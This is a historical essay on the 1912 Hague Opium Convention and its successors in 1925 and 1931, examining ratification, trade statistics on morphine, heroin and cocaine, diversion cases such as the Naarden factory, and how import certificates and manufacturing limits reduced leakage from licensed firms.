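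Sweden and Norway signed within two months. Switzerland signed in December 1913 but declared that it could not pass the necessary laws in the time allowed. At the July conference, every delegation present agreed to proceed with ratification except those of Britain, Germany and Portugal. Britain and Germany said that they fully supported the convention but wanted other states, particularly Austria-Hungary, Switzerland and Peru, to sign before they ratified it themselves.

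Peru agreed to sign on 9 July, the last day of the conference, but the American delegates heard a few hours after it had closed. Wright told the Secretary of State that there was every reason to expect the whole world to sign by the end of the year. He was not a neutral forecaster, since he had spent five years on the project and was urging the Senate to pass American drug laws.

A third conference, in June 1914, dropped the unanimity requirement. States that had ratified could now put the convention into force among themselves by signing a separate protocol, from 31 December 1914 at the earliest. Three days after the conference closed, an assassin killed Archduke Franz Ferdinand in Sarajevo. The war that followed cut communications before five delegations could sign even the closing document.

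Britain ratified the convention in July 1914, and sixteen states had done so by the end of the year, but ratification without the protocol did not put the convention into force. The United States, China and the Netherlands signed the protocol on 11 February 1915, Honduras followed in April and Norway in September, and no other state signed until 1919. Wright had named Germany, France, Britain and the United States as the places from which morphine and cocaine reached Britain's eastern colonies. The convention bound only one of these four, the United States, during the war.

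The peace settlement overrode this procedure. Under Article 295 of the Treaty of Versailles, ratifying the treaty also counted as ratifying the opium convention and signing the protocol. Each state then had to pass the necessary laws within twelve months of the treaty's entry into force, whether or not the parties had agreed on a date. The treaties with Austria, Bulgaria and Hungary contained the same terms. Versailles took effect on 10 January 1920, so the control clause began to bind Germany, Britain and France almost eight years after their delegates had signed the convention, and it still required only their best endeavours.

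By May 1921, thirty-eight parties had taken on the convention's duties, counting India and the British dominions separately, according to treaty papers His Majesty's Stationery Office collected that year. They included Peru and Bolivia, whose possible cocaine factories had worried Guesde. Switzerland and Persia, an opium producer, had signed but not ratified, and Turkey had not signed. Denmark was one of the first two states to ratify, in July 1913, but it never signed the protocol and so remained outside. Most of these gaps closed later. By the mid-1920s close to sixty countries had signed and ratified, according to UNODC's *The 1912 Hague International Opium Convention* (2009).

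### Whether the weaker text was worth having

The British delegates defended the result, writing that near-unanimity was essential and that they had accepted weaker rules on morphine and cocaine to avoid losing that part of the convention altogether. They also believed that the conference had established a new principle, that a government's duty to protect its own people from drugs extended to helping its neighbours do the same.

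The defence has some force. A cocaine treaty without Germany, which made most of the drug, would have left the main source untouched, and the British and French might not have restricted their own firms while German ones stayed free. The soft wording may also have made it easier for hesitant states to sign. When the war ended, the peacemakers could insert the finished text into the treaties instead of negotiating a new one.

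The delegates gave up firm wording to gain the co-operation of the largest producer, but they got less than they hoped. Germany signed in 1912, held back its ratification in 1913, did not sign the protocol, and took on the duties only after it had lost a war. If the other states had kept the firmer December text and let Germany stay away, Article 295 could have imposed those duties on Germany in 1920, though nobody in January 1912 could have planned on that.

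The negotiators may also have had more than two options. Several states signed with reservations. Persia and Siam, for example, exempted themselves from articles on China because they had no treaties with it. Germany might have accepted "shall" with a reservation for the powers of its individual states, while everyone else took on the firm duty. The British report does not mention such a proposal. Other producers might have copied the reservation or used it as a reason to hold back, but that would at least have shown which governments were unwilling to be bound.

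The delegates' last point was that a willing government could carry out the whole convention without waiting for the others. The 1914 protocol gave governments a formal way to do so. Britain had pressed harder than anyone for the rules on morphine and cocaine and had ratified the convention by then, but it did not sign the protocol. The convention took effect for Britain through the Treaty of Versailles, on the same day as for Germany.

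## What changed in the drug trade between 1912 and 1925

Writing in *Foreign Affairs* in 1925, Raymond Buell judged that the 1912 convention had "very little effect" on "the opium policies of the powers in their Far Eastern colonies". He was referring to opium smoking, and his examples were about smokers. The United States had banned non-medical opium in the Philippines in 1905, and Japan had been licensing addicts in Formosa, now Taiwan, since 1897, so neither policy resulted from the convention. Siam adopted licensing in 1921 but delayed applying it, presumably because it needed the revenue.

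Article 6 required states to "take measures for the gradual and effective suppression" of the making, sale and use of smoking opium, with due regard to each country's circumstances. According to Quincy Wright's *The Opium Conferences* (1925), Japan in Formosa and Britain in Burma had greatly reduced smoking by selling only to individually licensed addicts. The French, Dutch, Portuguese, Siamese and other British territories relied on state monopolies, shop licences and price controls, with little result except more smuggling. Their governments feared labour trouble among Chinese workers and wanted the revenue. In the Straits Settlements, the authorities cut licensed dens from 500 in 1909 to 200 in 1922 but sold more opium at a higher price, according to Inglis's *The Forbidden Game*, a popular history critical of British opium policy.

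Buell's remark bears on the reasons for failure, but it does not support the claim that the trade in manufactured drugs changed little. Article 6 had the firm "shall" that the control clause lacked, yet most of the colonies still did little. The article set no date, and nobody outside the colonial governments could rule that progress was too slow to count as "gradual".

Morphine, heroin and cocaine need separate evidence. The control clause did not bind Britain, Germany or Japan until 1920, so earlier figures show how the trade developed without it.

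### Morphine exports before 1920

Britain began recording its morphine exports separately in 1911. Ministers later gave the figures to MPs, and they appear in Hansard (1915) and Hansard (1916), the official record of Parliament. Recorded exports to Japan rose sixfold between 1911 and 1914, while Britain was proposing export certificates and signing and ratifying the convention. By 1914 they had reached about ten tonnes, enough for a billion ten-milligram doses, and made up 70 per cent of Britain's morphine exports.

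| Year | Britain's recorded exports to Japan (tonnes) | Japan's recorded imports from Britain (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| 1911 | 1.7 | no figure |
| 1912 | 3.6 | no figure |
| 1913 | 7.1 | no figure |
| 1914 | 10.0 | no figure |
| 1915 | 5.8 | no figure |
| 1916 | 3.3 | 17.2 |
| 1917 | 0.8 | 18.8 |
| 1918 | 0 | 3.5 |
| 1919 | 0 | 2.1 |
| 1920 | under 0.001 | 5.3 |

Inglis reprints the figures from 1916 onwards from returns that the two governments gave to the League of Nations. He also says that Britain sent fourteen tons of morphine to the East in 1914, but that figure matches Britain's exports to the whole world.

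Britain exported only about 66 kilograms of morphine directly to China in 1914. But Lord Robert Cecil, speaking for the Foreign Office, acknowledged reports that smugglers were taking morphine from Japan into Manchuria and China (Hansard, 1916). Smugglers may earlier have used Hong Kong in the same way. The colony took nearly half a tonne of British morphine in 1911 and almost none afterwards. A 1910 pharmacy law had restricted the import and sale of the drug there, but the trade figures don't prove that this law moved the traffic to Japan.

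In a February exchange in Hansard (1917), Sir William Collins, a member of Parliament who had represented Britain at The Hague, asked whether the government had official information that the morphine going to Japan was only for medical and legitimate purposes, and whether it would put the convention into force. Arthur Balfour, the foreign secretary, replied that what became of the drug was a matter for the Japanese administration. He also thought it would "not be desirable" to put the convention into force until every signatory had ratified it. Just over five years earlier, Britain's plan for the Hague conference would have stopped any shipment that lacked a certificate from the importing country.

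Collins raised the subject again in June 1917, this time citing the convention as a reason to restrict the traffic to medical use. Balfour replied that the departments concerned were considering what steps they could take (Hansard, 1917). Britain restricted the exports that October. The convention did not yet bind Britain, but Collins's appeal to it may have helped. The war probably mattered more, because it diverted morphine and shipping to other uses, and exports to Japan had already fallen by more than 40 per cent in 1915.

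The trade may not have shrunk as much as the British column suggests. Japan reported receiving about 47 tonnes of British morphine between 1916 and 1920, while Britain reported sending four. According to Inglis, nobody gave the League's opium committee a satisfactory explanation. British customs figures left out parcels sent by post, as Balfour had told Collins, and this could explain some of the gap. But the Japanese figures for 1916 and 1917 also look doubtful, because each is larger than Britain's recorded exports to all countries combined in 1914, the peak year.

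Some of the supply moved to Japanese factories. Formosa made no morphine before 1915. By the early 1920s Japan's colonies reported making over four tonnes a year, and the League's staff presumed that almost all of Formosa's output went to Japan. German delegates had warned at The Hague that production would move if only some countries restricted it, but this shift happened while hardly any country had a treaty duty to do so.

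### Laws passed between 1914 and 1924

The control clause asked for licences or registers and for ledgers, so new laws are the first place to look for its influence.

| Country | Law | Date | Likeliest reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Harrison Act | December 1914 | Domestic reformers, who used the convention as an argument |
| Britain | Regulation under the Defence of the Realm Act | July 1916 | The war |
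| Netherlands | Opium Act | October 1919 | The convention |
| Britain | Dangerous Drugs Act | August 1920 | The peace treaty, with the wartime rules as a starting point |
| Germany | Law to implement the opium convention | December 1920 | The peace treaty |
| Switzerland | Federal narcotics law | October 1924 | Pressure from abroad |

The Harrison Act made everyone who produced, imported or sold opium and coca products register with the tax authorities, pay a small tax and keep records. These measures were close to those in the control clause, and UNODC credits the convention with inspiring the act. Hamilton Wright, the American delegate at The Hague, had told Congress that the country needed a federal law to meet its treaty obligations. But the act became law about two months before the convention took effect for the United States, and in 1916 the Supreme Court rejected the argument that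 the treaty had required it.

Some American states had already passed their own bans. City AM's *The war on drugs began 100 years ago today*, a newspaper column hostile to prohibition, argues that these bans had laid the foundations of an illicit market before the Harrison Act. The convention probably helped reformers argue for a national law. The American constitution left the regulation of doctors and pharmacists mainly to the states, so a promise to foreign governments gave Congress a useful reason to act.

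Britain's regulation of 1916 had little to do with The Hague. The government used its emergency powers to stop unauthorised people possessing cocaine or opium, after alarm about soldiers buying cocaine in London. The regulation did nothing about the morphine going to Japan. The Dangerous Drugs Act of 1920, by contrast, met Britain's duty under the Treaty of Versailles by making the wartime restrictions permanent, according to City AM. The timing seems to fit, since Parliament passed the act seven months into the twelve that the treaty allowed. The war had also accustomed officials and the public to drug controls, and it is hard to say whether Britain would have passed such a broad act without that experience.

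Germany passed its law on 30 December 1920, less than two weeks before the twelve-month deadline in the Treaty of Versailles. The law's title named the 1912 convention, which leaves little doubt about why Germany passed it. Governments could still argue about how hard they had to try to control their factories, but the treaty fixed when they had to legislate, which Germany had not agreed to in 1912.

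The Netherlands, host of the Hague conferences, had been under the convention since February 1915 but took more than four years to pass its Opium Act. Even then, it had no rule making firms report how much morphine or cocaine they produced, which Inglis treats as neglect of the Hague code. Yet under the control clause, governments only had to try to make firms record their output in their own books, not report it to an official. Without such reports, the Dutch government could not tell whether its manufacturers kept to medical needs, but the omission may not have broken the clause.

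Switzerland declined to join in 1912 because its federal government had no power over the few chemical works that made the drugs. It passed a federal law on the subject in 1924 and ratified the convention in 1925. A willing government could therefore overcome the constitutional obstacle, which makes Germany's similar objection in 1912 look less decisive.

### Output and medical need

In 1915 the president of the Board of Trade told MPs that there were no statistics of morphine production in the United Kingdom (Hansard, 1915). For 1922 the British government could report 315,342 ounces. The Dangerous Drugs Act had obliged manufacturers to keep records, in line with the control clause, and the League was asking governments for annual reports.

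League of Nations staff compiled the reports into the *Summary of the Information Received from the Governments* (1924) for the conference that drafted the next treaty. Germany, Britain, Japan and the United States reported making a total of about 27 tonnes of morphine in 1921. The summary gives no French output figure, but France exported eight tonnes more than it imported between 1920 and 1923, so it must have been making morphine or selling old stock. The summary also has no figures for Dutch morphine or heroin output.

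Whether 27 tonnes was too much depends on the estimate of medical need. Stephen Porter, an American congressman, said in 1923 that the world needed at most 125 tons of opium a year for medicine and science. At the 10 per cent morphine content that the League's staff used in their conversions, that is roughly 12.5 tonnes of morphine, less than half of what the four countries made. But Porter was campaigning for limits on opium growing, so he had reason to estimate low. Anslinger and Tompkins give a later figure of 39 tons for the world's yearly need for the manufactured drugs, and by that standard the four countries' 1921 output was not obviously excessive.

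British morphine output rose from 4.2 tonnes in 1921 to 9 tonnes in 1922, but most of the increase did not add to the supply of morphine or heroin. Manufacturers turned 4.2 tonnes of the 1922 output into codeine, which the convention did not cover.

Comparing the amount of morphine left in each country per inhabitant avoids some of these problems. In the table, the amount left is the morphine made and imported, minus exports and, where governments reported it, the morphine that factories converted into other drugs. The quantities and populations come from the League's summary.

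| Country | Year | Morphine left for home use (kg) | Per person (mg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 1922 | 589 | 13 |
| Czechoslovakia | 1923 | 216 | 16 |
| Austria | 1922 | 146 | 24 |
| Germany | 1921 | 2,443 | 41 |
| Japan and its territories | 1921 | 10,965 | 142 |
| Japan and its territories | 1922 | 2,434 | 32 |

Japan's 1921 morphine figure is about eleven times Britain's for 1922. The true figure is somewhat lower, because Japanese factories turned some of this morphine into heroin and Japan did not report how much. But Japanese firms also made nearly two tonnes of heroin that year from Formosan morphine that did not appear in the import figures. Japan had 51 milligrams of heroin available per person in 1921, against about 4 in the United States.

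Japanese doctors very probably were not prescribing morphine on this scale. Japan reported exporting only five kilograms in 1921, and a year later the amount available had fallen by 78 per cent. Medical need does not fall that much in a year. The surplus probably went into stocks or over the border into China, where, according to Lord Robert Cecil's reports, Japan's surplus was going in 1916.

The fall could be a success for the convention, since Japan had come under it through the peace settlement and had to explain its figures to other governments at Geneva. But importers may have bought too much in 1921 and run their stocks down, and the returns do not distinguish between these explanations. Not every drug followed the same course. Japanese cocaine imports fell from about 2,060 to 195 kilograms between 1921 and 1922, while Japanese factories raised their output from 2,324 to 3,680.

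British heroin exports show how little licensing and record-keeping could restrain a lawful trade. In 1921 British firms made 351 kilograms of heroin and exported 42. In 1922, with the Dangerous Drugs Act in force, they made 899 and exported 738. Output fell to 329 kilograms in 1923, according to provisional figures. The control clause did not require Britain to limit production, so the 1922 increase did not breach it. Nobody could use Article 9 to prove that 738 kilograms was too much either, because it set no figure for medical need.

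Switzerland offers a rough comparison because it had not ratified the convention and had no federal drug law until 1924. Its morphine output rose from 450 kilograms in 1920 to about 2,500 in 1922, and its heroin output from 143 kilograms in 1920 to 774 in 1921. These increases are consistent with business moving to the country without the duty. But British output also rose steeply, although Britain had both the duty and the law. American morphine output fell by more than 40 per cent between 1921 and 1922. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the clause, because it covers so few countries and years and because prices and stocks were still unsettled after the war.

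### Smuggling

Illicit trade is hard to measure directly, but some of the figures for lawful trade make little sense without it. Danzig, a port city under League protection, had about 340,000 inhabitants. In 1921 it imported 1,535 kilograms of morphine, heroin and cocaine, or about four and a half grams per person. If all of it had been morphine, that would have been about 450 ten-milligram doses each. Imports fell to 304 kilograms in 1922, which was still a great deal for a city of that size.

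Switzerland imported 881 kilograms of cocaine in 1921 and made another 732. It reported consuming 255 kilograms and exporting none. More than 1,350 kilograms were therefore still in storage or had left the country unrecorded.

Canada's experience shows the limits of a domestic law. Canada introduced licences for drug imports in late 1919, and its government reported that lawful imports had since fallen greatly. Between 1922 and 1923, lawful imports of morphine fell from 263 to 177 kilograms and those of cocaine from 93 to 48. In the same report, the government said that smugglers were bringing in large quantities of all these drugs. Lawful imports may have fallen because doctors prescribed less, or because addicts were buying from smugglers instead.

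China banned the manufacture of morphine, and the League's summary lists lawful imports of only 25 kilograms for some 436 million people. Nobody believed this was the country's real consumption. *Opium Evil Up to League*, a contemporary article, described China as "deluged" with morphine during the war and blamed the war for halting the work of The Hague. "Deluged" is a campaigner's word and not a measurement, but the unexplained Japanese surplus lends it some support.

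India had the same trouble with cocaine, and in both countries the success of a strict domestic law depended on what happened in foreign factories.

Even governments that meant to comply could add to the drugs in circulation. The Treaty of Versailles bound Germany to the control clause but also required it to pay reparations, some of which it paid in heroin. Belgium received 107 kilograms in a single delivery in December 1923, when it already had a considerable stock from earlier deliveries, and it exported more than 72 kilograms that year. These deliveries and exports were lawful, and the League's summary does not suggest that the Belgian heroin went to smugglers.

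### Verdicts on the convention

The best-known praise of the 1912 convention is in the preamble to the 1925 treaty, printed in the UK Foreign Office's *International Convention relating to Dangerous Drugs* (1928). The states that negotiated the treaty noted that the 1912 convention had "produced results of great value", but added in the same sentence that smuggling and abuse "still continue on a great scale". The praise is weak evidence that the convention worked, because governments seldom describe a treaty they have joined as a failure. The complaint deserves more weight because it was the states' reason for negotiating again.

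Later defenders have mostly valued the convention as a foundation. May (1950), who had served for many years on the international control bodies that grew out of it, credits it in *The Evolution of the International Control of Narcotic Drugs* with turning a moral obligation to co-operate into a legal one and with setting principles that still applied when he wrote. Anslinger and Tompkins say that its rules for domestic control, though sometimes vague, had "stood the test of time". UNODC describes it as useful as "an advocacy tool", which fits the Harrison Act and Collins's questions in Parliament. None of this shows that less morphine or cocaine reached smugglers before 1925.

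*Esters of Morphine*, a 1953 article in the United Nations' *Bulletin on Narcotics*, calls the convention "not, however, very effective" because heroin manufacture kept growing and huge quantities passed easily from lawful factories into illicit trade. League figures for the early 1920s only partly support this, since heroin output fell in Japan in 1922 and in Britain in 1923. The article's detailed evidence comes mostly from the later 1920s.

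The article's explanation is more useful than its verdict. It blames the word "legitimate" in Article 9, which imposed a firm duty, rather than the phrase "best endeavours". Heroin counted as legitimate if the manufacturing country's law allowed a company to make it, whatever happened to it after export. The article also criticises Article 14, also a firm duty, because nobody had the authority to apply its test for new drugs. Herluf Zahle, the Danish president of the conference that drafted the 1925 treaty, made a similar point about the whole settlement. Quincy Wright quotes him as saying that the Hague conference had adjourned "without leaving behind it either organization or permanent machinery".

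British exports of manufactured drugs to Japan collapsed, Japan's lawful supplies shrank sharply in 1922, and the main manufacturing countries that had no national drug law in 1912 had one by the end of 1924. It is therefore too sweeping to say that this trade changed little. The narrower claim, that the control clause failed to stop lawfully made drugs from reaching smugglers, is well supported, and Danzig alone is strong evidence for it.

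It is hard to tell how much the clause contributed to the improvements, because it never operated alone. Before 1920 it bound few of the exporters. When it did bind them, it came with the twelve-month deadline in the peace treaties, and from 1921 a League committee was asking governments about their figures. Germany's law and Japan's falling imports, if they count as successes, can be credited to the deadline and the committee at least as much as to the words "best endeavours". The Swiss and Danzig figures are weak evidence that the clause failed, because Switzerland had not yet ratified and Danzig was an importer whose suppliers owed the main duties over manufacture.

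The lack of earlier figures also weakens the test. Nobody knows how much morphine Britain made in 1912, and governments had not yet required manufacturers to keep records.

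## What the 1925 and 1931 drug treaties added

If drugs kept escaping from lawful factories because of weak wording and the lack of an administrative system, diversion should have fallen once governments had corrected both. A League of Nations committee began promoting import certificates in 1921. A treaty signed in 1925 replaced the control clause and created a supervisory board, and another in 1931 limited how much each country could manufacture. Diversion from licensed factories fell steeply in the early 1930s, but most of these changes took effect within five years of one another, so it is hard to say which of them caused the fall.

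### The Advisory Committee and its certificate

The League's Advisory Committee on Traffic in Opium and Other Dangerous Drugs consisted of government representatives. The first members came from Britain, China, France, India, Japan, the Netherlands, Portugal and Siam. All of these countries except China ran opium-smoking monopolies in the Far East, according to Renborg (1964), a former League official.

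At its first session, in May 1921, the committee discussed how to carry out Articles 12 and 13 of the 1912 convention, the best-endeavours articles on imports and exports. It chose the import certificate system, which Britain had used during the war and had proposed in an early form in 1911. The League's Council and Assembly endorsed the plan in 1921, and the committee drew up a model form in April 1922. The League of Nations' *Studies and Documents regarding the Working of the System of Import Certificates* (1935) describes the system's history.

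*The Opium Conferences* reports that thirty-four states had accepted the certificate by the 1925 conference, although no treaty yet required it. The soft articles therefore had some effect once a committee turned them into a procedure. But smugglers could still get drugs as long as one manufacturing country did not ask for certificates.

### "Shall control"

Forty-one states sent delegates to a conference in Geneva from November 1924 to February 1925. The American delegates had orders not to sign any agreement that did not limit opium and coca growing to medical and scientific needs. They walked out on 6 February, and the Chinese delegates left the same day. But in their parting memorandum, the Americans conceded that the draft improved on the 1912 convention in its treatment of manufactured drugs.

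The text printed by the UK Foreign Office shows how much firmer the new rules were.

| Subject | 1912 convention | 1925 convention |
|---|---|---|
| Makers and traders | "Best endeavours to control" | "Shall control" |
| Factories | Licensed premises, or a register | Licensed premises only |
| Permission to trade | Licence, permit or official declaration | Licence or permit |
| Lawful purposes | "Medical and legitimate" | "Medical and scientific" |
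| Exports | Best endeavours to supply only licensed buyers in signatory states | Import certificate for each consignment |
| Supervision | Governments exchange laws and statistics | Permanent Central Board, with a world court for unsettled disputes |

A government could no longer satisfy the control article with a list of factories or with existing regulations that fell short. It also had to punish breaches with "adequate penalties". But the article still did not require officials to inspect a factory's books. Article 18 also kept softer wording for trade with countries outside the convention. A party that found the certificate rules impossible to apply to such a country had to follow them only "so far as the circumstances permit".

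The convention needed ten ratifications, seven of them from states that would help to appoint the Board. It did not take effect until 25 September 1928, more than three years after the signing, and the control clause still applied in the meantime.

### One consignment through the system

Suppose that in 1935 a wholesaler in Prague orders ten kilograms of morphine from a factory in Basel, and the goods travel through Austria. The League's study describes the steps:

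1. The wholesaler applies to the Czechoslovak authority, which issues an import authorisation for the customs office and an import certificate for the seller. The certificate says that the ministry is satisfied that the morphine is solely for medical or scientific use.
2. The wholesaler sends the certificate to Basel with the order.
3. The factory presents the certificate to the Swiss authority, which issues an export authorisation in triplicate. One copy travels with the goods. Another goes to Swiss customs, which returns it after confirming that the morphine has left. The Swiss authority sends the third copy to Prague.
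4. Austrian officials let the consignment through only if they see the copy travelling with it. Nobody may lawfully send it elsewhere without a certificate from the new destination.
5. Czechoslovak customs checks the goods on arrival, and the wholesaler signs for them.
6. The Czechoslovak authority returns the third copy to the Swiss authority, stating how much arrived.

If ten kilograms leave Switzerland for Prague and only six arrive, the Swiss authority learns that four are missing. The League's study lists this check among the chief improvements of 1925, because under the earlier version an exporting government had no regular way to learn whether its exports had arrived.

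The system still had weak points. If the wholesaler forged the certificate, the Prague authority might not find out until it received its copy of the export authorisation, when the morphine could already be on its way. In 1935 the Advisory Committee therefore recommended that importing governments send a duplicate certificate directly to the exporting government. Governments could also issue genuine certificates bearing the names of notorious traffickers, which the committee had urged them not to do. The convention's transit rules also did not cover the post, and by 1935 smugglers were hiding drugs in letters, books and newspapers.

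### One country's yearly account

The Permanent Central Board monitored whole countries rather than the single shipments that certificates covered. Its eight members were chosen for their expertise and impartiality, and none could hold a post that made them directly dependent on a government. Every three months, parties sent the Board figures for their imports and exports, broken down by country. Once a year, they reported manufacture, consumption, stocks and seizures.

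The Board could then draw up a balance for each drug. The figures below are invented.

| Morphine in one year | Kilograms |
|---|---|
| Stock at the start | 300 |
| Made | 2,000 |
| Imported | 100 |
| **Available** | **2,400** |
| Used at home | 500 |
| Exported | 900 |
| Turned into other drugs | 600 |
| Stock at the end | 250 |
| **Accounted for** | **2,250** |
| **Left to explain** | **150** |

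Factory losses, careless book-keeping or smuggling might explain the 150 kilograms. The Board could also compare the 900 kilograms of exports with the amounts the buying countries reported receiving. But it had no power to question drugs that a government bought for its own purposes, such as supplying an army.

If the Board suspected that excessive quantities of drugs were building up in a country, or that the country might become a centre of the illicit traffic, the Board could ask for an explanation. If the explanation was unsatisfactory or never came, it could report the matter to all the parties and recommend that they stop exporting drugs there. A government could reject the recommendation, but it had to say so and, if possible, explain why. These powers also covered countries that had not joined the convention.

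The Board had no inspectors, so the accuracy of its calculations depended on the returns governments sent. Some sent hardly any. In 1930 the Advisory Committee reported that Central and South American states had submitted only 25 of a possible 140 annual reports over seven years, according to the newspaper article *Traffic in Drugs*.

The League's staff made a similar calculation for the years before the Board began work in 1929. They compared export and import figures and concluded that at least 100 tonnes of manufactured drugs had left countries with licensed factories for unknown destinations between 1925 and 1929. Renborg calls this a very conservative estimate.

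### The Naarden factory

The Naarden chemical factory in the Netherlands accounted for some of those drugs. The Dutch government investigated it and gave the Advisory Committee a report, which the committee discussed in January 1929. According to *Drugs*, published in New Zealand's *Poverty Bay Herald* the following month, the firm had bought much of its supply in Switzerland and exported it through Vienna. Sir Malcolm Delevingne, the British delegate, attributed to the firm 113,000 ounces (about 3.2 tonnes) of heroin, a tonne of morphine and a smaller quantity of cocaine. More than two tons of these drugs were for China. The Japanese delegate said that China's medical need for heroin was less than 5 per cent of what Naarden had sent.

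Another newspaper report, *Drugs from Holland* (1929), dates nearly two tons of the heroin to 1927 and quotes Delevingne as saying it would have met Britain's needs for twelve years. The committee's president said Naarden had accounted for a third of the world's production of narcotics. This is almost certainly wrong, since German factories alone converted more than four times Naarden's total recorded quantity of drugs into other products in 1929. The president may have meant only heroin, or only the illicit trade.

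The control clause already bound both the Netherlands and Switzerland in 1927. The Dutch government told the committee that the factory was "no longer permitted" to handle the drugs, so it had presumably had permission before. If so, the Swiss exporters were supplying an authorised buyer in another signatory state, which satisfied Article 13 of the 1912 convention. Changing "best endeavours" to "shall" would have made no difference to those shipments. The Swiss delegate admitted that his government had been imprudent, because it had believed the Dutch firm was thoroughly respectable.

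One Swiss firm had sent 60,000 ounces of heroin, about 1.7 tonnes, to Naarden "in transit". Under the certificate system, the exporter would have needed approval for each consignment. To import the heroin, the Naarden factory would have needed Dutch officials to certify that it was solely for medical or scientific use. If the heroin was only passing through, the Swiss would have needed a certificate from the country of its final destination. A careless or corrupt official could still have signed, but the decision would have been on record under the ministry's name.

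The Dutch government closed the business, and the authorities in Vienna arrested or deported its agents there. But the president told the committee that the main trafficker and his chief Swiss agent were already working from another country. The committee concluded that controlling the trade would not be enough without limits on production, and asked the League's Council to have a plan drawn up.

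### Benzoylmorphine

Chemists make heroin by attaching two acetyl groups to a molecule of morphine. If they attach a benzoyl group instead, they get benzoylmorphine, which has similar effects and no medical advantage. A buyer could easily recover the morphine from it. Heroin and benzoylmorphine are both morphine esters.

The 1925 convention controlled a list of substances that included morphine, heroin, cocaine and their salts, but it did not cover benzoylmorphine, which is an ester of morphine. Article 14 of the 1912 convention had covered any new derivative that research showed to be similarly harmful, but the 1925 convention replaced the chapter containing that article between its parties. A government that joined the stricter convention therefore owed the other members less with regard to benzoylmorphine than it had under the looser one. The manufacturers had stayed just outside a precise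 definition, as an AI developer might stay just below a legal computing-power threshold.

According to *Esters of Morphine*, six tonnes of benzoylmorphine were shipped to the port of Dairen in 1928, destined for China. The authorities seized 1,350 kilograms, and more than four tonnes got through. That year L. A. Lyall, an expert adviser to the Advisory Committee, told the committee that the 1912 wording covered every derivative of morphine and asked whether that convention was still in force. It was, because the 1925 convention did not take effect until September, so any government that wanted to control benzoylmorphine already had a treaty reason to do so.

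The open wording therefore helped by covering a drug nobody had thought to list, but it did not stop the trade because nobody had the authority to apply the test. The 1925 convention provided a procedure for new drugs. The League's Health Committee would consult an international health office in Paris and make a recommendation, which bound only the governments that accepted it. The Committee did not finish extending the rules to all morphine esters and preparations containing them until 1930.

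Switzerland imposed full control on 1 February 1930, and Germany acted in the same year. The figures below show how much morphine their factories turned into drugs that the 1925 list did not cover, including codeine, which doctors prescribed widely.

| Year | Germany (kg) | Switzerland (kg) |
|---|---|---|
| 1929 | 18,620 | 5,475 |
| 1930 | 9,060 | 1,875 |
| 1931 | 4,060 | no figure |
| 1932 | 5,195 | no figure |
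| 1933 | 4,861 | no figure |

*Esters of Morphine* estimates that the medical products German firms made in this way needed about six tonnes a year. That leaves 12.6 tonnes in 1929, and adding the 3.6 tonnes by which the Swiss figure fell the following year gives about 16 tonnes. The Board estimated, without claiming accuracy, that about 12 tonnes of morphine were available for the illicit traffic as esters in 1929. Some firms may also have been stockpiling before the new controls. Even the lower figure equals 1.2 billion ten-milligram doses.

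The convention's list omitted benzoylmorphine, but its reporting rules still covered it, because governments had to state separately how much of a controlled drug their factories turned into products outside the convention. The German and Swiss surpluses appeared under that heading.

### Factories beyond the treaties

When manufacturers met in London in 1930 to discuss quotas, a southern European country claimed a share, saying it had exported over two tonnes of morphine and over four tonnes of heroin in the first half of that year. The League's staff could find no trace of these drugs in other countries' import figures. Renborg, who tells the story, does not name the country, but it was almost certainly Turkey. Foreign firms had recently opened drug factories there, and the country belonged to neither the 1912 nor the 1925 convention.

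According to Renborg, some western European manufacturers had moved to a southern European country because the 1925 convention was severely restricting their exports. The Advisory Committee asked that country's government to send a representative, and its foreign minister faced severe criticism in public session. Renborg writes that the government immediately cancelled the manufacturers' licences and joined the conventions, though he was recalling events three decades later and may have compressed them. Similar exposures followed in two other southern European countries.

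The Board could recommend an embargo against states outside the treaty, but an embargo stops drugs from entering a country. It would hardly have hurt Turkey, which grew its own opium and was exporting heroin. That left public criticism as the League's main tool, and it seems to have worked even though Turkey had no treaty duty.

### Limits on manufacture

The Advisory Committee's plan for a new treaty would have divided world drug manufacture by quota among the countries that already had factories. At the 1931 Geneva conference, most delegates refused to give those countries a virtual monopoly. The French delegate Gaston Bourgois and the Japanese delegation produced a different scheme almost overnight. Delevingne, who had backed the quotas, read *The Times* through the remaining meetings. The main points of the new scheme became the 1931 convention.

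Governments sent the Board estimates of their imports under the 1925 convention, but these were not binding. The 1931 convention, reproduced with minor later amendments in United Nations' *Convention for Limiting the Manufacture and Regulating the Distribution of Narcotic Drugs* (1947), made estimates the basis of a legal limit. By 1 August each year, every government had to estimate how much of each drug it would need the following year for medical and scientific use, for conversion into other drugs and for stocks. Four independent experts, called the Supervisory Body, examined the estimates. They could ask questions but could not change a figure without the government's consent. If a government sent no estimate, they made one for it, whether or not it had joined the convention.

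A country could manufacture enough to cover its estimated use and conversion, fill lawful export orders, and top up its stocks, minus what it imported and any seized drugs it put to use. Suppose the country in the invented balance had estimated its needs correctly and already held the stock it wanted. Its limit for morphine would be 500 for use, plus 600 for conversion, plus 900 for export, less 100 imported, or 1,900 kilograms. It made 2,000, so it would have to explain the excess and make 100 kilograms less the next year.

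The new convention also dealt with two older gaps:

- Its list named heroin "and the other esters of morphine". According to May, new drugs made from the main opium or coca alkaloids came under control automatically while the Health Committee decided what to do with them.
- A government that received an order for five kilograms or more from a country outside both conventions had to check with the Board first. If the shipment would take that country over its estimate, the government had to refuse. The 1912 export article had not covered such countries.

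The Board could now order an embargo for the rest of the year on any country whose imports threatened to exceed its estimates, instead of only recommending one. Renborg quotes the League Assembly as saying in 1934 that the Board had imposed such embargoes several times in the previous year.

### What the fall in diversion shows about cause

By 1935 tighter control had "reduced lawful manufacture to the level of world needs", according to the League of Nations' *Report to the Council on the Work of the Twentieth Session* (1935). May puts reported heroin manufacture in 1933 at 1,347 kilograms, less than half the amount Delevingne had attributed to Naarden alone.

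The same report said that the illicit traffic had not decreased, because secret factories now supplied much of it. Police and customs officers found 54 of these factories between 1929 and 1936, including 16 in 1934 and 17 in 1935. Most were small laboratories, often in or near countries that grew opium. The committee inferred from falling prices on the clandestine market that the traffic was as large as before. That evidence is weak, because most prices fell during the Depression and a loss of customers would also have made drugs cheaper. The factories do show that closing the lawful route pushed some of the business underground. The treaties succeeded in reducing diversion from licensed firms, but their effect on the number of people taking the drugs is much less certain.

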